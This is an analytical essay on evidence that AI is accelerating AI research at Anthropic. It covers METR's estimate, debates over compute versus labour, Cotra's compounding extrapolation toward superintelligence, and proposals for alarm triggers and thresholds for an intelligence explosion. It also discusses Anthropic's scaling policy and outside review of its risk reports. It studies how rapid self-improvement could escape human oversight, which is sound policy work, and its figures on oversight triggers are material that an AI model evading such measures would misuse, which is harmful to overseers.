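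METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life". So AI has so far helped mostly by making people faster, and the feedback loop still depends on human researchers.

Besides training compute, the computing power used to run experiments could also have grown. Tadepalli (2026) discusses this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, using Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas to test, so the company has good reason to double its experiments too. Progress then doubles, whereas it would have risen by only 46% with the same number of experiments.

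Labour accounts for 55% of that doubling and the extra experiments for 45%. If we apply this split to METR's 80%, AI directly accounts for 44% of the acceleration, computing power for 36%, and everything else for the remaining 20%.

How the credit divides between AI and experiments depends on how easily Anthropic could get more chips. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI, reports Tadepalli's own test of this. For AI to deserve 80% of the credit it shares with experiments, the cost of extra computing power would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time the company doubled its use. That seems steep, but chips have been scarce, and a chip running an experiment can't be used for training or serving customers. The summary also quotes a researcher interviewed by METR who said that only ideas and computing power held them up now, not code.

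Whether METR and Tadepalli really disagree depends on what "due to AI" means. If AI disappeared tomorrow, there would be little reason to run most of the extra experiments, so in that sense AI caused nearly all of the speed-up. But a large part of the speed-up would also disappear if the supply of chips stopped growing. The second counterfactual is more useful for prediction, because a feedback loop that needs more chips in each cycle can't run faster than companies can buy them.

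### Cotra's compounding extrapolation

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew much more dramatic conclusions from METR's figures. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument runs backwards from the doubled pace:

1. If AI doubles overall progress without any help from faster-growing training runs, software must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
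2. If labour and experiments matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of that, so 4- to 9-fold.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about the old rate. AI's help must therefore keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, the gain might need to be about tenfold.

Tenfold here means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. This is worth more than a team of ten, because ten people spend much of their time coordinating. Anthropic staff informally report a similar gain, of about twelvefold, but informal reports were also the weak point of the April survey.

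The extrapolation starts from there and assumes each round of the feedback loop is faster than the last. In Cotra's naive version, AI becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person, within a year.

How soon that happens depends on how strongly the acceleration compounds. The table below is a simple illustration, not Cotra's own model. It starts at twice the old pace, so the next year's worth of progress takes six months. The pace then rises by a fixed percentage after each year's worth of progress.

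| Rise in pace after each year's worth of progress | First year's worth | Second | Third | Fourth | Time until the model reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | never |
| 20% | 6 months | 5 months | 4.2 months | 3.5 months | 36 months |
| 41% | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3.0 months | 2.1 months | 20 months |
| 100% | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 3 weeks | 12 months |

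The row with no rise and the row with a 20% rise differ by only a month after two years' worth of progress, although only the second has a singularity. The extrapolation depends on whether the pace was still rising at the end of the year that began in October 2025. METR's main estimate can't show this because it is an average over that whole year.

The starting point is doubtful too. If AI has raised the pace only 1.3-fold, as the estimate with all developers suggests, Cotra's first two steps imply a gain in labour of less than threefold. Tadepalli's argument also suggests a smaller gain than Cotra assumes. If Anthropic expanded its experiments in step with its researchers' productivity, a 2.5- to 3-fold gain would be enough to explain a doubling. The loop would then run on more chips and less extra labour than Cotra assumes, and it couldn't compound without still more chips.

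AI probably takes over the easiest research tasks first. The tasks that remain, such as judging which experiments are worth running, may limit progress more and more as the rest speeds up. METR's evidence also comes mostly from well-specified tasks, and AI may be improving faster at those than at the work research still depends on people to do.

However, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. Sceptical forecasts have also done badly. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra's extrapolation is consistent with the data and more plausible than it was a year ago. It is still a poor central forecast, because its most important assumption, that each gain will keep producing a proportionally larger one,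 has the least evidence behind it.

### Telling a feedback loop from a single step

Later scores are the simplest way to tell a one-off advance from a steeper slope. Mythos was 5.8 points above a line that rises 13.6 points a year. If a one-off advance caused that gap, Anthropic's later models would stay 5.8 points above the line. If the slope had doubled instead, the gap would reach 5.8 points after about five months and 13.6 after a year. The unreleased models in METR's data suggest that Anthropic's case is more than a one-off advance.

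But a steeper slope could also come from several human advances in a row. Other kinds of evidence bear more directly on the cause:

| Evidence | If people made a one-off advance | If AI is driving a lasting loop |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Progress speeds up after a particular discovery or a larger training run | Progress speeds up a few months after each stronger model goes into internal use |
| Origin of new ideas | Researchers can trace the main gains to people | AI proposes and tests a growing share of the ideas that work |
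| Work with an older AI model | Research slows down little | Research slows down a lot, and by more with each generation |
| A fixed number of chips for experiments | Pace returns to normal in either case | Pace stays high as long as AI keeps improving |

The timing so far fits a loop reasonably well. Mythos went into wide internal use on February 24, too late to do much for Opus 4.7 but early enough to help with the models Anthropic was training in the summer. But Anthropic's staff, budget and supply of chips were growing over the same months, which could also explain a speed-up.

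An experiment would be more convincing. Anthropic could randomly assign research projects to teams with the newest model or to teams with one from a year earlier, and measure how long each team takes to reach a stated result. This would measure AI's contribution without relying on researchers' opinions of their own speed. However, it would slow the company's research while it is racing competitors, since half the teams would have worse tools, and it would miss any benefit that spreads from one team to another.

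Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a less demanding step, in which companies would report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. Figures on computing power that separated experiments from training would do much to settle the dispute between METR and Tadepalli. The share of research done by AI is harder to interpret, because AI could perform 90% of the work by volume while people still make the few decisions that determine the pace.

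Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations the kind of internal access its own risk assessors have. If two teams examined the redacted evidence separately and both put AI's share near 80%, that figure would have much stronger support than METR's estimate has now, even if the public never saw the data.

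## Setting an alarm before the evidence is complete

Anyone who waits for conclusive scores, or for a second team to check the redacted evidence, may get the answer too late to use it. The alternative is to agree in advance on a trigger, an observation that falls short of proof but is enough to start a response. Any such trigger will sometimes go off when no response is needed, so choosing one means weighing false alarms against missed warnings.

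### What each mistake costs

Suppose a response, such as tighter security and closer monitoring, costs 1 unit, and an intelligence explosion does 20 units of damage if nobody has prepared for it. Responding now would prevent all of the damage. You could instead wait six months to learn whether the explosion is real and respond only if it is, but by then a share s of the damage would be unavoidable.

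Responding now has a loss of 1, and waiting has an expected loss of p(1 + 20s), where p is the probability that the explosion is real. So responding now has the lower expected loss when p is above 1/(1 + 20s).

| Damage that a six-month wait lets through | Probability above which responding now is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 10% | 33% |
| 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 9% |

An alarm that is usually wrong can therefore be worth acting on. The test that Ho and colleagues simulated gave a false alarm 38% of the time. If you start with a 5% chance that an explosion is under way, and the test never misses one, an alarm raises that chance only to 12%. That is still above 9%, the threshold for responding if waiting would allow half the damage.

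The numbers are invented, but the required probability depends on the cost of the response as well as on the damage. In the bottom row, a response that cost only 0.1 units would be worth starting at a probability of 1%. It therefore makes sense to set several triggers, so that cheap measures start early and expensive ones later. A response that takes longer to complete also needs an earlier trigger.

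People stop responding after a few false alarms, and the formula leaves out this harm. This is a good reason to keep the early responses modest.

### The fire alarm debate

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no signal would ever get people to agree that it was time to act. (Artificial general intelligence means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

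Yudkowsky argues that people look at one another to decide whether worrying would be embarrassing, and everyone sees other people looking calm. A fire alarm makes leaving no longer embarrassing because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that AGI will have no fire alarm, meaning no signal that everyone accepts as a reason to act, because even the people closest to a breakthrough often can't tell how near it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction in uranium was very unlikely three years before he built the first reactor. So people who wait for experts to agree that AGI is close may still be waiting when it arrives.

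Katja Grace replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that the fire alarm argument puts too much weight on a single decisive signal. People often ignore real fire alarms until they see others leaving. They also act on many disputed risks without such a signal, because evidence and argument gradually make concern respectable. She thinks it is worth looking for other ways to make caution less embarrassing instead of giving up because there is no alarm.

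Recent events give some support to both Yudkowsky and Grace. At a July 2025 workshop, Newman, Khan and colleagues found that some observers took the use of AI in research as a sign of rapid acceleration to come, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software (*When AI Builds AI*). Yudkowsky expected this kind of disagreement. But when METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, AP (2026) reported it the same day, and Cotra called it the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. The finding didn't produce agreement, but it gave worried people a number from an outside evaluator to cite, which is closer to what Grace described.

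Yudkowsky's argument is stronger against waiting for a consensus to form by itself than against agreeing on a trigger beforehand, because people who have agreed on a trigger can act without first agreeing that the danger is real.

### The share of research done by AI

A good trigger would go off before the capability curve bends, and the share of research that AI does is a natural candidate. In the model of partial automation, growth stops slowing down once that share passes 72%, but at 75% each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by only 3%. Nobody could see so small a change in benchmark scores, but a company that measured the share accurately would know it had passed the threshold.

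The warning could still be short. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to fully automating it about six months later, at the end of that year.

Measuring the share is difficult because research has no natural unit. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics and recommend using them in combination. Several of them bear on the share:

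| Metric | What would suggest more automation | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time, tracked by software | Less time spent coding and more spent checking AI's work | People may check less because they are careless, not because AI needs less checking |
| Number of researchers | A fall in staff while progress continues | Budget cuts also reduce staff, and a growing company can automate while it hires |
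| Use of computing power | More of it goes to running AI inside the company | A company can classify the same work as research or as product development |
| Actions AI may take without approval | A longer list | A person can approve everything without reading it |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | A rise | Chip prices and salaries move it too |

The last metric is easy to misread. If a company spends $6 billion on computing power and $2 billion on researchers, computing power's share of the total is 75%. A 50% rise in chip prices would lift it to 82% without any automation, and a doubling of salaries would lower it to 60%.

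Experiments are harder to distort. Chan and colleagues suggest giving the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. If AI alone did best, that would suggest people were no longer adding much, at least on those tasks. But such trials are expensive, and their results are hard to compare over time because participants differ in skill.

Some evidence suggests that measures of this kind move early. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code merged per engineer was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and climbed faster in 2026. METR's period of faster progress begins only in October 2025. However, the amount of code merged overstates the gain in productivity, and such a measure will also turn upward when little has changed.

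Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 is another example. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, about a month of progress. On a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A trigger based on the research test would have registered a much larger change than one based on the index. The test is noisy, though, since the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than its successor, Mythos 5.

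If a high score on a metric triggers costly limits, companies have a reason to keep the score low. They also have a reason to publish only flattering results, as Chan and colleagues warn about benchmarks. So far this has mattered little for the automation metrics, because they don't trigger limits. Anthropic and OpenAI both report some of these metrics, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that neither has proposed a level that would trigger limits.

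### Generation time as a signal

Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can approach a singularity only if generation time falls rapidly towards zero. A steady fall would therefore be a warning sign, but it may not be an early one, because generation time falls during the bend and small changes are hard to see. Suppose the first generation takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The first four take 6.0, 5.4, 4.9 and 4.4 months. If delays and early finishes typically change each generation's length by a month, the trend is barely visible after all four, which together take almost 21 months.

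Public release dates are a poor substitute. A company can release small updates more often without improving the loop, or use a new model internally for months before anyone outside hears of it. Brinsa describes the day a model became available to most Anthropic staff as one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment, but outsiders usually don't know that date. A company that wanted to look slow could count several internal models as one generation, so a reporting rule would have to define what starts and ends a generation.

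### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus, the economist whose tests the IMF cited, looked for warning signs in national statistics instead. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper published in revised form in 2021, he asked what the economy should look like if computers were about to cause runaway growth.

The answer depends on whether computers can replace other inputs. If machines can easily replace workers, cheaper computing leads firms to use more machines, and the share of income going to owners of capital rises towards 100%. Growth then speeds up because capital, unlike the number of workers, can grow without limit. If machines can't easily replace workers, the work that only people can do limits growth. The same applies to what people buy. Cheap computing can't raise overall growth much if people still spend most of their money on housing,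 meals and haircuts.

Nordhaus derived several tests for an approaching singularity. Productivity growth and wages should accelerate. Capital should grow faster than output, its share of income should rise, and computers and software should become a larger part of the capital stock. Most of the tests failed. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were rising, but so slowly that extrapolating them put a singularity about a century away. The 2021 version of the paper also concluded that the singularity was not near.

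This was good evidence that the economy was not already changing in the way the theory requires. The estimate of a century is much weaker, because it assumes the slow trend continues. Suppose capital's share of income is 40%, so the ratio of capital's income to labour's is 2 to 3. Capital's share would take about 90 years to reach 80% if that ratio grew by 2% a year, but only about ten years if it grew by 20% a year.

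Like other national statistics, the tests would give little warning of an explosion inside a few AI companies. They could also give false alarms, since capital's share can rise because companies have more market power or housing has become more expensive. But a single company can't easily manipulate national statistics. Chan and colleagues' measure of computing power as a share of research spending is much like Nordhaus's test applied to one company. It would move sooner but be easier to distort.

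### How Anthropic worded its threshold

Anthropic has written a trigger of this kind into its safety policy. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, the threshold for automated AI research can be met in either of two ways. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has two conditions:

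- The company must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

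Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one.

The wording makes the alarm go off early because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one, and AI's role only has to be plausible. That is sensible if missed alarms do more harm than false ones.

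The choice of baseline can have the opposite effect. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* records that the October 2024 version compared progress with the average from early 2018 to early 2024. Using the fastest period without much AI help can set a much higher threshold. On Epoch's public index, for example, the record score rose by 8.3 points a year before the 2024 break and 15.5 after it. Doubling the earlier rate would take about 17 points a year, and doubling the later one 31. The rate of 19 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 would pass the lower threshold but fall far short of the higher one.

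Anthropic's planned response is mostly security and oversight. It includes ambitious security research, keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development, testing its models' alignment, and publishing risk reports with outside review. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry be able to make a strong argument that even a state-backed team couldn't steal and misuse their models, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard if competitors don't. Ord lists stronger options, such as monthly limits on capability gains and enforced pauses. Those would be more burdensome, so they would need a trigger with fewer false alarms.

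### What METR found wrong with the risk reports

Anthropic's February report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR objected in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if everyone chose that answer, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 50%, so a survey like this can't support a trigger set at 9%, or even 33%.

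Anthropic contacted the five people who first gave a higher answer to clarify, but didn't contact those who had given the lowest one, so the follow-up could only make the model look less capable. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, and treated the one-sided follow-up as a minor problem.

A more serious criticism was that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. If AI did all the coding, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously without any model replacing the staff. METR recommended earlier indicators, such as improvements in algorithmic efficiency and spending on inputs to research.

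METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested the model itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a key field of research. Evidence from public use isn't available for a model that stays inside the company. By August, Anthropic had such a model in Model 2, which it didn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

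Anthropic had revised the threshold by its August *Risk Report* (2026). It still put itself below a doubling, though SiliconANGLE quotes it as "less confident in this assessment" than before. METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold and, according to Brinsa, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's suggestion matters because a yes-or-no answer leaves out how likely it is that the threshold has been crossed. Suppose the best estimate of the speed-up is 1.95 and it is typically off by 0.3. The true figure then has a 43% chance of being above the threshold of 2, but a company that compares only its best estimate with the threshold will report that it hasn't been crossed. A 43% chance should be more than enough to set off a trigger meant to give early warning.

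### Triggers that rest on forecasts

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who read METR's assessment that week, thought Anthropic had already met it. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

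Acting on a forecast is reasonable here because it takes several models to measure a rate, and by then the faster models are already doing research. The forecast was also a small extrapolation. Mowshowitz reports that estimates of the speed-up had risen from at least 1.5 in late September to about 1.7 and then 1.9. Some of that rise came from adding unreleased models to the data, so it doesn't show that the pace rose by that much in a few weeks.

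But the word "expect" is too vague for a trigger. The threshold doesn't specify when the doubling must happen or how probable it must be, so two people who agreed on every fact about the current models could still disagree about whether the threshold had been met. Someone who was confident in 2024 that AI would double the pace by 2030 could have declared it met immediately, while someone who required 90% confidence might wait until the doubling had happened.

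A forecast also depends on the model behind it. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take about a 40-fold gain in its researchers' productivity. Redwood Research guessed about fivefold, and understood the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eightfold. By October, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a gain of about twelvefold, which would be well above both outside estimates but less than a third of Anthropic's. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning or let a third party review it.

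The company can also change the rule. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to revise a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if it hasn't. This flexibility can correct a badly written rule, but it also removes much of the benefit of agreeing on the rule in advance, because people will argue again about whether the danger is real when the alarm goes off.

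### Who holds the data

Anthropic wrote the threshold, collects the data, makes the forecast and decides whether it has met the threshold. It has disclosed more than it had to, and its November announcement went against the obvious incentive to stay quiet. But outsiders couldn't have made that announcement, because most of the evidence is private. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the February review, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. It could redact the autumn assessment but not veto its publication, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on what Anthropic removed.

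Outside review also takes time. METR published its review of the August report on November 5, almost four months after the date the report covers. If progress had doubled in speed, AI would have advanced in that time as much as it used to in more than seven months.

Outsiders could get the data sooner in several ways. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting on matters such as how companies use their computing power and how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. Confidentiality would let companies report without helping their competitors. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would get more evidence about one company, but it is a poor way to monitor a whole industry every month.

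Confidential reports would be most useful with a more precise trigger. For example, the trigger could be when an evaluator who sees the data when the company does judges that there is a 25% chance that progress on a fixed index will double in speed within six months. The evaluator could still be wrong, but after many such forecasts people could check how often the events given a 25% chance happened.
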